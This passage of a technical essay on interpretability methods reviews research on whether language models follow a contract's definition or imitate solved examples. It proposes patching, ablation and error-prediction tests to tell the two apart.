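### When examples overrule an instruction

The best behavioural evidence on this kind of conflict concerns instructions. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told 13 models to answer every question in a certain way, for instance with "USA". Next came 1 to 50 questions with replies the researchers had already written for the model, all of which broke the instruction in the same way, for instance with "EU". The model then answered one more question freely.

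Five of the instructions required a fixed word or sentence. Averaged over all conversation lengths, the share of final answers that followed these instructions ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, with a mean of 27%. For several models, the share fell to half or below after a single contrary reply. Eight other instructions called for fuller answers, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier replies were in French. For these, the share ranged from 4% to 70%, with a mean of 43%.

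The averages depend on which lengths the researchers chose. Half of the twelve lengths had eight or fewer contrary replies, so a model that always obeyed at those lengths and never at longer ones would average 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 49% on the fixed answers. These scores did not correlate significantly with general ability as measured by GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

Camassa and Shiller attribute the difference between the two groups of instructions to how varied the answers are. In a follow-up with three models, they asked for a one-word classification of each question, which requires reading the question but produces repetitive answers. They also asked for a few sentences on a fixed topic, which produces varied answers without requiring the model to read the question. On average, models followed the classification instruction 43% of the time, close to the 39%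 for a fixed word, and the two versions of the fixed-topic instruction 57% and 69% of the time. Gemma-3 27B and GPT-5.2 fit the explanation, but Llama 3.3 70B did the opposite, following the fixed-word instruction 99% of the time and the ones with more varied answers only 51% and 73%. For many models, then, a question whose answer is a single weekday may be especially easy for examples to disrupt. One-word answers are convenient for measuring logits, but a tester should also ask some questions that need a full sentence.

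Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-answer instructions 87% of the time when they agreed with its trained values or the facts ("The earth is round"), but 6% of the time when they did not. Examples might likewise override an odd definition more easily than a familiar one.

Reasoning before answering raised scores substantially. GPT-5.2 rose from 17% (the paper also gives 10%) to 64% on the fixed answers, and from 57% to 92% on the fuller ones. Hermes-4 70B rose from 2% to 68% and from 4% to 60%, respectively. In one of the remaining failures, Hermes wrote in its reasoning that the response should be "USA" but then answered "EU". In another, it wrote that the earlier replies were in French and that the user had asked for Russian by mistake, and then translated into French, consistent with that reasoning.

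Asking a model which source it will follow is not reliable either. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction 13.8% of the time but followed it 93.1% of the time.

An instruction to say "USA" states the answer, but a definition supplies only part of what the model needs. The model must combine the definition with the payment clause and the notice day. A wrong answer after solved examples may therefore mean that the model followed the examples, or only that it could not combine these pieces in the first place. In the study by Camassa and Shiller, the contrary replies also appeared as the model's own and broke the instruction every time, whereas the Monday and Tuesday cases appear in the user's prompt and fit the definition. The percentages therefore can't be applied to contracts, but they do show that repeated examples can override an instruction that a model is plainly able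 to follow. Similarly, in the study by Goworek and Dubossarsky, a single later sentence could reverse a redefinition.

### Copying from the examples

Camassa and Shiller suggest that induction heads cause much of the repetition, although they did not examine any model's internals. Suppose a model has to supply the next word of the prompt "Notice Monday, payment Tuesday. Notice Tuesday, payment Wednesday. Notice Friday, payment". An early head marks the two payment days, "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", as having followed "payment". At the final "payment", the induction head uses those marks to attend to both days and raises their logits.

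Both days are wrong for a Friday notice. The head could not produce "Saturday", because "Saturday" does not occur in the examples. Simple copying can therefore explain a model that repeats "EU", but not one that continues the "next day" pattern. This also suggests choosing examples that do not contain any day another process would give as the answer. Copying from them then produces a distinct wrong answer, which is easy to recognise.

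Models can also copy a whole word at once. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of an entire word. To find concept induction heads, the researchers repeated a sequence of random tokens ending in a word such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took one head's output at the token just before the word's second appearance and patched it into a run in which other tokens replaced the first copy of the sequence, including the word. If this raised the probability of "ax", the word's second token, the head was probably carrying the whole word. Concept induction heads tend to attend to the last token of a word, where models usually collect its meaning, while token induction heads attend to the next token to be copied.

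The researchers then ablated each group in turn, replacing the heads' outputs with their average on unrelated documents. Without its main concept heads, Llama-2-7b became worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but copied as well as before. Without its main token heads, it could no longer copy random tokens but could still do the other tasks. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, and weaker for single-token words, which the names of the days often are.

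Concept heads make imitation harder to rule out. Rewording the examples would interfere with token copying, but a concept head might still carry a payment day from an example to the answer.

Llama-2-7b kept copying English words after ablation of either group alone, because the other group was enough to copy them. To rule out copying, a tester therefore has to disable both groups together.

### Inferring a rule from the examples

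To continue the "next day" pattern, a model has to work out what the examples have in common and apply it to Friday. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry information about the task that a set of examples demonstrates. They combined these heads' outputs into a single vector, called a function vector, as follows:

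1. Run the model on many prompts with solved examples of one task, such as giving a word's opposite, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
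3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and select the heads that raise the probability most. For GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the researchers selected 10 of 448.
4. Add up the selected heads' average outputs for one task.

If āⱼ is the average output of head j on correct examples, the score in step 2 and the vector in step 4 are

effectⱼ = P(right answer, with head j set to āⱼ) − P(right answer), and v = Σ āⱼ over the selected heads.

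The researchers then added v to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt that contained a new word but no examples. Across six tasks, average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly when given proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. The vector worked well when added about a third of the way through the model and had much less effect when added in late layers. This suggests that the vector starts a computation that later layers carry out, rather than supplying the answer.

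For the contract, a tester could extract a function vector from "next day" examples and add it to a prompt that has Definition B and no examples. If the answer changes from Sunday to Saturday, the vector carries the pattern strongly enough to override the definition. This would not show that the heads used to build the vector are also responsible when the examples are in the prompt, which the tester can check by disabling those heads. The choice of heads may also depend on the selection method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes selecting heads by how far their outputs depart from a predicted average, instead of by patching. When the researchers changed the prompts used for selection, seven to ten of the ten heads stayed the same.

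Disabling induction heads alone would probably not stop a model from inferring a rule. Evidence for this comes from HAPAX, a training method that Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) describe in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models with about a billion parameters each on the same text. For one model, they excluded from the training objective the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier repetition. Those tokens stayed in the model's input, but it was not trained to predict them.

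The HAPAX model was much worse at copying, with accuracy at repeating random sequences 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its attention heads ever showed a strong induction pattern, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. It still learned many tasks whose answers have to be produced rather than copied, such as naming a country's capital. It did better than the ordinary model on 13 of the 22 such tasks where the difference was statistically significant. When the researchers removed every example that contained the right answer, it did better on 26 of 28.

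The earlier version of the paper, *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), shows that the HAPAX model did better than the ordinary model on some tasks and worse on others. On naming the next item in a series, the closest of these tasks to the "next day" pattern, the HAPAX model scored 27.6% and the ordinary model 10.7%. But on classifying the sentiment of a text, the HAPAX model scored 15.8% and the ordinary model 64.1%. A sentiment task has only a few possible answers, so the right one usually appears in the examples, and the ordinary model may have gained much of its lead by copying it.

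A stricter version of HAPAX, which also left out near-repetitions, did better than the ordinary model on only 7 of 24 tasks, or on 16 of 26 when the right answer was kept out of the examples. This version had lost more than half of its training signal, so its weaker result does not show that copying is necessary. These were small models, and neither version removed copying entirely. Still, function-vector heads developed in both and remained important for tasks that could not be solved by copying. If a contract tester disables the induction heads and the model still answers "Saturday", it may well be using function-vector heads to follow the "next day" pattern.

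### Heads for instructions and heads for examples

Disabling one source of the answer is informative only if the other source depends on different attention heads. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared function vectors extracted from examples of a task with those extracted from short written instructions for it, such as "Map country names to their capitals", for 50 simple tasks.

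Instructions needed a different control, because they contain no answers to shuffle. The researchers replaced each instruction with text that was useless for the task but had about the same length and probability. The replacement was a sequence of unrelated tokens, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task. The closest equivalent for a contract definition is to replace it with the definition of another term.

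In each model they took the 20 heads with the largest effects for examples and the 20 with the largest effects for instructions. The two lists shared seven heads in both versions of Llama-3.2-3B and four in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap is small but far greater than chance, since two random lists of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would share fewer than one on average.

The two processes also have more in common than the overlap suggests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the heads selected for instructions each raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.7 percentage points when the task was given as an instruction and 0.4 points when it was given as examples. The heads selected for examples each raised it by an average of 1.5 points with examples but only 0.2 with instructions. Disabling the instruction heads would therefore probably weaken the model's use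 of examples too, while disabling the example heads should have less effect on its use of instructions.

When Davidson and colleagues added both vectors at once, accuracy was higher than with either alone in three of the four models they focused on. The exception was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the layer they used seems to have been a poor choice. The gain suggests that the two vectors carry different information, but in some cases adding one of them twice worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from a larger change in the same direction. The two vectors always represented the same task, so the experiment does not show which would determine the output if a definition and examples disagreed.

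These instructions refer to tasks the model already knows, whereas a contract definition gives it new content. Some of the heads that Davidson and colleagues found for instructions may therefore not be involved when the model uses a definition, and their list may omit the heads that look up a defined term. A tester has to use contracts to find those heads.

### Heads behind a learned shortcut

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, show how to find and disable attention heads that respond to a misleading cue. They trained GPT-2 to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. About 0.3% of the training reviews contained one of two actors' names, one of which appeared only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. The model's accuracy on positive reviews was 84.1% when the reviews named their original actor and 54.3% when the researchers inserted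 the name of the actor from the negative reviews.

Using path patching between that name and a random name of the same length, the researchers traced the shortcut to a few attention heads in late layers, mainly one in the last layer. These heads attended to the name and pushed the model towards a label. They received information about the name mostly from early MLP layers, especially the first. To check this, the researchers took reviews with a random name and patched in only the activations along this route. The patch reproduced a little over half of the accuracy drop that the "negative" actor's name caused on positive reviews. Disabling these heads considerably reduced the shortcut's effect and did little harm to the rest of the classification.

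GPT-2 learned this shortcut in training, whereas the "next day" pattern comes from the prompt, so there is no reason to expect the same heads to produce both. The same procedure still applies, because it needs only two inputs that differ in the misleading cue and are otherwise identical. The partial result also suggests that disabling a route that reproduces only about half of an effect may leave much of the imitation in place.

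### Four prompts

A contract test can apply this by combining the definition and the examples in four ways. The notice in the question always arrives on Friday, and the examples are the Monday and Tuesday cases. If a prompt omits the definition or the examples, neutral text of the same length replaces them.

| Prompt | Applying the definition | "Next day" pattern | Ordinary meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
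| Definition B only | Sunday | no pattern to follow | Monday |
| Examples only | no definition to apply | Saturday | Monday |
| Definition A and examples (agreeing) | Saturday | Saturday | Monday |
| Definition B and examples (conflicting) | Sunday | Saturday | Monday |

The definition-only prompt tests whether the model can apply Definition B without conflicting examples. If it can't, a wrong answer to the conflicting prompt is no evidence that the examples interfered. The examples-only prompt tests whether the examples are strong enough to produce the pattern. If the model answers "Monday" there, its "Sunday" in the conflicting prompt is little evidence that it can resist imitation, because the examples had little influence even without the definition.

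The agreeing prompt is the most like ordinary use, but its answer is the least informative. It becomes useful when the tester disables parts of the model. A Saturday notice reverses the roles of the two definitions, so that the pattern agrees with B and conflicts with A. Such questions help show whether the results depend on one definition being more natural, although the ordinary meaning gives the same answer as A in these cases.

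### Disabling each source

The tester finds the definition heads by patching individual heads between Definition A and Definition B in prompts without examples. The tester finds the example heads by leaving out the definition and patching between the "next day" examples and examples that show payment two days after the notice (Monday to Wednesday, Tuesday to Thursday). For a Friday notice, these two patterns give Saturday and Sunday respectively, so the same logit difference, D = logit(Saturday) − logit(Sunday), measures both effects. Heads found by both searches need a separate test, because disabling them removes some of the influence of both the definition and the examples.

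The tester then disables each group of heads while the model processes new contracts. To disable a definition head, the tester replaces its output with its average output over contracts that exclude each day of the week equally often. This removes information about which day is excluded but keeps information that the contracts share. For an example head, the tester averages over examples with many different intervals between notice and payment. The tester also disables the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers to measure how much damage any such change does.

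The explanations predict different answers to the conflicting prompt. In the table, we assume that a model with neither a definition nor examples uses the term's ordinary meaning.

| Explanation | Nothing disabled | Definition heads disabled | Example heads disabled | Both disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | Sunday | Monday | Sunday | Monday |
| Examples only | Saturday | Saturday | Monday | Monday |
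| Both, definition stronger | Sunday | Saturday | Sunday | Monday |
| Both, examples stronger | Saturday | Saturday | Sunday | Monday |

The last row describes a model that uses the definition but gives the wrong answer because the examples outweigh it. Its answers would match those of a model that ignored the definition. Disabling the example heads distinguishes the two models, because the model in the last row then gives the answer that the definition requires.

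The agreeing prompt can show whether the model needed both sources. If the answer stays "Saturday" when the tester disables either group alone but becomes "Monday" when the tester disables both, either source was enough. If disabling either group alone produces "Monday", the model needed both. If the answer stays "Saturday" even with both groups disabled, the tester has probably missed some of the heads or a route through the MLPs.

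Answers alone can still hide a contribution. In the illustration from the first section, the definition added 3 to the score of the day it required, the examples added 2 to Saturday, and the ordinary meaning added 4 to Monday. If those contributions stay the same across the four prompts, the scores are:

| Prompt | Saturday | Sunday | Monday | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition B only | 0 | 3 | 4 | Monday |
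| Examples only | 2 | 0 | 4 | Monday |
| Definition A and examples | 5 | 0 | 4 | Saturday |
| Definition B and examples | 2 | 3 | 4 | Monday |

This model answers "Monday" to three of the four prompts and seems to respond to neither the definition nor the examples alone, although each affects its scores whenever it is present.

With one more prompt, Definition A without examples, the tester can also find out whether the examples weaken the definition's influence or only compete with it. In the illustration, switching from Definition A to Definition B lowers D by 6 both without the examples (from 3 to −3) and with them (from 5 to −1). The examples therefore push the answer towards Saturday without weakening the definition's influence. If the switch lowered D by only 2 when the examples were present, they would be weakening that influence. A probe at the payment clause could then help show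 whether information about the excluded day no longer reaches the clause, or reaches it but has less effect afterwards.

The tester should repeat the whole test with different numbers of examples, as Camassa and Shiller did with contrary replies. A model may apply the definition after two solved cases but follow the pattern in the cases after twenty. It would therefore be useful to report the number of examples at which the answer changes, and how much the definition and the examples each contribute to the answer below and above that number.

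## Checking the trace before relying on it

The tester uses probes, patches and ablations to build a trace, an account of which parts of the model carried information from the definition to the answer. A trace can be wrong even when every measurement behind it is accurate, because a patch may activate a pathway that the model does not normally use, and an ablation may fail to reveal one that it relies on.

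### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace can change an answer in exactly the expected way even if the model never uses that subspace. Their toy network shows how. It takes a number x, spreads it over three units and combines them:

units = (x, 0, x), output = 0 · first + 2 · second + 1 · third.

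The output always equals x, and only the third unit carries x to it. The first unit also holds x, but the output does not depend on it. The output does depend on the second unit, but that unit is zero for every input.

Suppose a tester takes a run with x = 1 and patches in the activation from a run with x = 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The runs differ along this direction because of the first unit, but the patch splits the difference between the first two units. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The tester would conclude that this direction carries x, although the third unit, which really carries it, has not changed.

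A search for the subspace that holds the excluded day could go wrong in the same way. It could combine a trace of the word "Sunday" that no later layer uses with a direction that could push the answer towards Sunday but along which the activation is the same under both definitions. The risk is greatest inside an MLP layer, because many directions of the layer's internal activation have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found such a subspace in GPT-2, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task they studied. They also found a valid one in the residual stream, where they think the problem is less likely, and confirmed its role with further experiments.

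One of their checks is to remove the part of a direction that the next step ignores and patch along the rest. A much smaller effect suggests an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects sound directions. In the toy network, patching the third unit gives 5, but patching along what remains of that direction gives only 1.8. The misleading direction gives 2.6 on the same check, so the sound one looks worse.

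Removing part of a direction shortens it, and these numbers depend on whether its length is then restored. Wu and colleagues leave it short. They note that the original code restores the length, and say that this makes the apparent illusion larger. That claim seems mistaken, since both directions give 5 at full length. But their objection still holds, because neither version of the check separates the sound direction from the misleading one in this network.

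Wu and colleagues also point out that the suspicious patches in GPT-2's MLP layers produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model gets 91.6% of the cases right. Makelov and colleagues had measured the shift in logits instead. This is another reason to report how many answers change as well as the size of the effect. Reporting both isn't a complete safeguard, since the misleading patch in the toy network changes the output completely.

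Wu and colleagues would call such a subspace a real fact about the network, not an illusion. But in a contract test, the tester needs to know whether the subspace contributed to this answer in an ordinary run. The tester should therefore search the residual stream first and compare the patched activations with those from ordinary contracts. In the toy network, a 2 in the second unit would stand out because no input produces it. If the subspace is in an MLP layer, the tester should also patch the whole layer. If copying the entire layer from contract B has no effect but copying one of its subspaces does, the model probably doesn't use that subspace to reach the answer.

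### Backup components

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues, who found that later components can become active when an earlier one is ablated. Suppose a head that reads the definition adds 3 to D, the difference between the scores for Saturday and Sunday. When the tester disables it, a later head that had added nothing now adds 2.5. D falls by only 0.5, so the first head seems to matter little.

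The tester can correct for this by repeating the ablation while holding the later heads at their values from the intact run, as in path patching. D then falls by the full 3, and the gap between 3 and 0.5 is due to the backup. The tester must also check what the backup uses. If it also uses the definition, the model still applies the definition after the ablation. If it follows solved examples, the model reaches the same answer in both runs, but from the definition in the ordinary run and by imitation in the ablated one.

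A backup may also work only on familiar questions. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small models to classify strings of parentheses, then made every attention head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on unfamiliar ones often changed substantially. The two changes were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that redundant circuits compensate on familiar data, although they did not identify any. A contract tester should repeat ablations on unusual contracts, such as those that exclude a Wednesday, before deciding that a head plays no part.

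### Several explanations for the same results

More than one trace can fit all the measurements. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that has to choose a gender. The model might represent gender directly, or it might use a person's profession as a stand-in. Both interpretations are reproducible, so a tester can decide between them only by using new data on which their predictions differ. A tester with two traces of a contract answer should likewise look for a contract on which the traces predict different payment dates. If the traces always predict the same date, they may describe two routes that both exist, and the tester should report both.

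Checking every step of a trace can rule out some of its rivals. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, divide the model and the proposed explanation into matching steps. For the Business Day contract, the steps could be to find the excluded day and then to count forward from the notice. The method needs one map that translates activations into statements such as "Sunday is excluded" and another that translates them back. The tester then makes four comparisons:

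- Run the explanation from the beginning and check that it agrees with the model's state after each step.
- Give each step of the explanation the model's own previous state and check that it predicts the next one.
- Replace everything the model has computed up to a given step with the explanation's version and check that the answer stays the same.
- Do the same for one step at a time.

Testing the steps separately is not enough, because errors can add up. If each of five steps fails on 5% of contracts, the whole explanation could fail on as many as 25%. Each comparison gives a failure rate, so the tester can calculate a confidence interval for it. For example, ten failures in 200 contracts is a rate of 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 9%.

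The maps can make a false explanation look right. If a map can be any function, it could recover the whole prompt from the activation, calculate the payment date, and then select an activation that makes the model print that date. The match would be perfect, but only because the map had calculated the date. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

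Restricting the map helps, as in distributed alignment search, which allows only a rotation and a limited number of directions. However, a restricted map may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. It also helps to run the random-weight control used for probes and to repeat the search with a deliberately wrong explanation, such as one that treats the named day as the only day that counts. If either control does almost as well on new terms, the original match provides little evidence about the model.

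### Predicting which answers will be wrong

The strongest check is to use the trace to predict which unseen questions the model will get wrong, and to record the predictions before the model answers. Past accuracy gives every question the same chance of an error, so it can't be used to predict which ones the model will get wrong. The model's confidence, measured by the probability it gives its answer, can be used to rank the questions by how likely an error is. The trace is useful for this purpose only if it ranks them better than confidence does.

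Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, made this comparison on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, would work like this on contracts:

1. Use contracts that the model answers correctly to locate the state that carries the excluded day.
2. Take that state from a new contract and insert it into runs on, say, 50 of the earlier contracts with various notice days.
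3. Count how often the model gives the date that the new definition would require in each of them. A low count predicts a wrong answer to the new contract.

The method needs no examples of wrong answers. It tests whether the state still does its usual job when everything around it changes.

Huang and colleagues then changed details that should not affect the answers, such as the language or wording of a question. Counterfactual simulation predicted errors best under eight of ten such changes. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two limits. A probe trained on the last token of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones had an AUC of 0.955 on ordinary questions, but only 0.627 when the currency changed. The AUC of counterfactual simulation fell less, from 0.907 to 0.856.

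Another of their experiments resembles imitation of solved cases. The model saw two examples from one country, then had to name the country of a city that was always in a different one. The table compares four of the seven countries they used, and its confidence figures come from the best of four measures.

| Country in both examples | Model's accuracy | AUC of confidence | AUC of counterfactual simulation |
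|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

Confidence worked well when the examples did little harm but became much less useful as the harm increased. The usefulness of counterfactual simulation hardly changed. That is encouraging for a contract test with "next day" examples, although the model in that test would have to read the definition in the prompt, whereas it had learned which country a city is in during training.

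The advantage depends on knowing how the model does the task. Huang and colleagues could describe only the shared multiple-choice format for a large set of exam questions on many subjects. Confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation on the ordinary version of those questions, 0.810 against 0.785. The choice of state also matters, because some early states passed almost every swapping test but predicted errors poorly. The model probably computes these states correctly whether or not it goes wrong later. When reading a contract, the model could store "Sunday is excluded" correctly and then miscount the days, so the tester should also check a state that comes after the counting.

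These AUCs come from test sets in which half the answers were wrong. In ordinary use, errors may be much rarer. Suppose 40 answers in 1,000 are wrong, and a method flags 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It would flag 36 wrong answers and 96 right ones, so most of the flags would be false alarms, though they could still help a lawyer decide what to check.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

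Li and colleagues made a different kind of prediction, about whole models. They trained 270 small transformers on strings of parentheses that fitted two rules equally well. The first rule requires a string to have as many opening as closing parentheses, and the second also requires them to be properly nested. The training data included no strings such as "))((", which satisfy only the first rule.

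The researchers looked at how each model processed familiar strings. In some models, an attention head detected the places where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Of the models that mostly followed the rule, 68% had such a head.

On models held out from the analysis, the head predicted the nesting rule with an AUC of 0.85. Training settings alone, such as the number of layers, predicted it better (0.95). But when the researchers held out every model with a particular combination of settings, the settings predicted no better than chance (0.54), while the head still reached 0.73. Inspecting the head was therefore most useful when the easier method, predicting from settings, had no similar models to draw on.

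A second experiment, with 79 models that turn statements into questions, gave weaker results. Of the models with the relevant head, 76% followed the more complex rule. The published figures imply that about two-thirds of all 79 models did so, which is only slightly lower.

Most surprisingly, models followed the nesting rule more closely after Li and colleagues ablated the attention patterns of some heads that predicted it. A trace can therefore predict behaviour well without describing what causes it. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that states with a causal role were the most reliable predictors. The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues compared many models, whereas Huang and colleagues compared questions put to the same model. A contract tester usually has only one model, so they can't compare hundreds to learn which patterns go with which rules. Even a very successful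 prediction should supplement patching rather than replace it.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, planned for the second half of 2026, that will publicly test this kind of prediction. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new wording, renamed variables, typos or irrelevant information. They must predict whether the model will still solve the problem after that type of change. An answer counts as fragile if the model fails on most of the changed versions.

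The organisers plan to provide 150 problems for developing methods and 30 unpublished ones for the final test. With at least eight models, the final test will have about 240 cases, but these are far from independent because they share the same 30 problems. Changes to a problem can greatly lower a model's score. In examples the organisers selected, GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% on one problem after it was reworded, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 60% to 30% on another after typing errors were added.

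Štefánik and colleagues tested two simple methods on an eight-billion-parameter model. A probe was right 58.4% of the time and a classifier that uses the model's confidence was right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The reported uncertainties are 7.5 and 10.1 percentage points, so the probe may be little better than guessing. Entrants may use weights, activations, output probabilities and other external signals. An entry could therefore win without explaining anything about the model's reasoning, and an interpretability method has to beat the confidence classifier to show that using the model's internals helped. The organisers plan to publish the final ranking in December 2026.

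A contract version could use the same format. Entrants would receive a contract, a type of change to it (such as a different excluded day or twenty more pages of text), and a model that gives the right payment date for the original. They would then predict whether the model still gives the right date after the change.

### Closed models, long contracts and larger models

With a closed model, outsiders can run only the behavioural tests, though they can also use the model's confidence if the developer's service returns probabilities. They can check what the developer finds inside the model if the developer uses the trace to predict which contracts the model will get wrong and publishes the list. Anyone with ordinary access can then try those contracts on the model.

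The main obstacle with long contracts is the amount of computation. A 60,000-token contract in a model with 80 layers has 4.8 million combinations of token and layer, compared with 6,400 for the short prompt discussed earlier, and each run takes longer. It is therefore even more important to start with large pieces, such as whole definitions and clauses. Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of computation, since every new question requires many extra runs. Huang and colleagues tried it on a 13-billion-parameter model, where it reached an AUC of 0.877 on ordinary questions about cities, compared with at most 0.649 for confidence. They did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required.

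A finding in a small open model is a poor guide to the mechanism in a larger one, and may not even hold for another model of the same size. Li and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random starting weights or the order of their training data. In the most extreme case, accuracy on the unfamiliar strings varied by more than 90 percentage points. They expect this variation to shrink but not disappear in larger models.

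Tracing a small model can still help a tester decide what to test in a larger one. If the trace predicts errors when two definitions name neighbouring days, for example, the tester can give the larger model contracts with such definitions. The same pattern of errors would be only weak evidence of a similar mechanism, because quite different mechanisms can fail on the same hard questions.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

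Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model might write, "The contract excludes only Sunday, so Saturday counts," and then take the payment date from that sentence without attending to the contract again. The definition still caused the answer, but only through the written text. A tester who keeps that text fixed and patches the definition may see no effect and wrongly conclude that the model ignored the definition.

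The tester therefore has to test two links. To test whether the definition determines the text, the tester changes the definition, or patches its activations before the model starts to write, and lets the model write everything again. To test whether the text determines the answer, the tester changes the sentence in which the model restates the definition, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. For a Friday notice, the possible results are:

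| Definition in the contract | Definition in the written reasoning | Answer if the model relies on its text | Answer if it returns to the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (not Sunday) | A | Saturday | Saturday |
| A (not Sunday) | B | Sunday | Saturday |
| B (not Saturday) | A | Saturday | Sunday |
| B (not Saturday) | B | Sunday | Sunday |

The model may also correct the altered sentence. This is evidence that it referred back to the contract, and the tester should record these cases separately. If the model restates the definition several times, the tester has to change every remaining restatement, since the model could take its answer from any of them.

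A five-day project by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz on how models reason about 92 invented criminal cases showed why all restatements of a fact need to be changed. When they removed a fact from the charges, this mainly affected the sentences that repeated it. They suggest that the repetitions would also have to be removed to see how the model draws conclusions from the facts, but they did not have time to do this.

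To measure each sentence's importance, JeaniceK and colleagues replaced the sentence with an alternative from the model, let the model continue, and recorded how often the verdict changed. Sentences with an unusually large effect are called thought anchors. In these cases, the anchors were mostly sentences that recalled facts, whereas in earlier work on mathematics they were mostly sentences that made plans or corrected mistakes. The researchers also measured how much attention each sentence received, which correlated only weakly with its effect on the verdict (0.23), and how much removing it changed the probabilities of later sentences.

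The measures mostly identified different sentences as important. The researchers judged this by eye, and the disagreement may come partly from their using different models for different measures. It is still a good reason not to call a sentence important based on one measure. For a contract, the most relevant measure is whether the payment date changes when the restated definition is changed, because this tests whether the date depends on the definition.

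They also interrupted the reasoning after each sentence and made the model give a verdict immediately. The verdict sometimes changed late in the reasoning. In the contract test, the same method shows when the model settles on a date. If it already answers Saturday before restating the definition, the answer may not come from the written reasoning.

The best probe used the model's activations to predict which verdict the model would give if interrupted, and it was right for up to 95% of sentences in new cases. A linear probe was right for 72% in one comparison. Some other probes were right only about a quarter of the time, apparently because they always predicted the same verdict. If so, always predicting the opposite verdict would have been right about three-quarters of the time, which makes the linear probe's 72% no better than a constant guess, though 95% is still a good result.

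### From results to a verdict

The table gives verdicts for the most useful patterns of results. "Patching" means replacing the excluded day, and "prediction" means predicting errors on unseen contracts better than confidence does. The behavioural tests include prompts with conflicting examples. Using a term's ordinary meaning counts as imitation when the model defaults to it because of its training.

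| Behaviour | Probe | Patching | Ablation | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right under both definitions | Finds the excluded day | Gives the predicted date | Only definition heads matter | Succeeds | Applied |
| Right under both definitions | Finds nothing | Gives the predicted date | Only definition heads matter | Succeeds | Applied |
| Right under both definitions | Finds the excluded day | Gives the predicted date | No effect until backups are held fixed | Succeeds | Applied, with backups |
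| Same answer under both definitions | Either result | No effect | Only example heads matter, or neither group does | Succeeds with a trace of the examples or habit | Imitated |
| Right until examples conflict | Finds the excluded day | Shifts the scores but not always the answer | Both groups matter | Succeeds in showing when examples win | Mixed |
| Right under both definitions | Finds the excluded day | Works only in a subspace of an MLP layer | No effect | Fails | Undetermined |
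| Right under both definitions | No access | No access | No access | Not tested | Undetermined |

The behavioural result still holds when the mechanism is "undetermined". If the model gets every contrast pair right, its answers depend on the definition.

The tester should give patching and prediction more weight than the probe. If patching succeeds but prediction fails, the trace may describe a real step but omit the one where errors arise, so the tester should look at later steps before choosing a verdict. If prediction succeeds but patching fails, the trace may show a pattern that only accompanies the right answer, like the heads that worked against the nesting rule, and the tester should leave the verdict undetermined.

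The verdict may also differ between short and long contracts. If it does, the tester should report a separate verdict for each, because an average would not be accurate for either.
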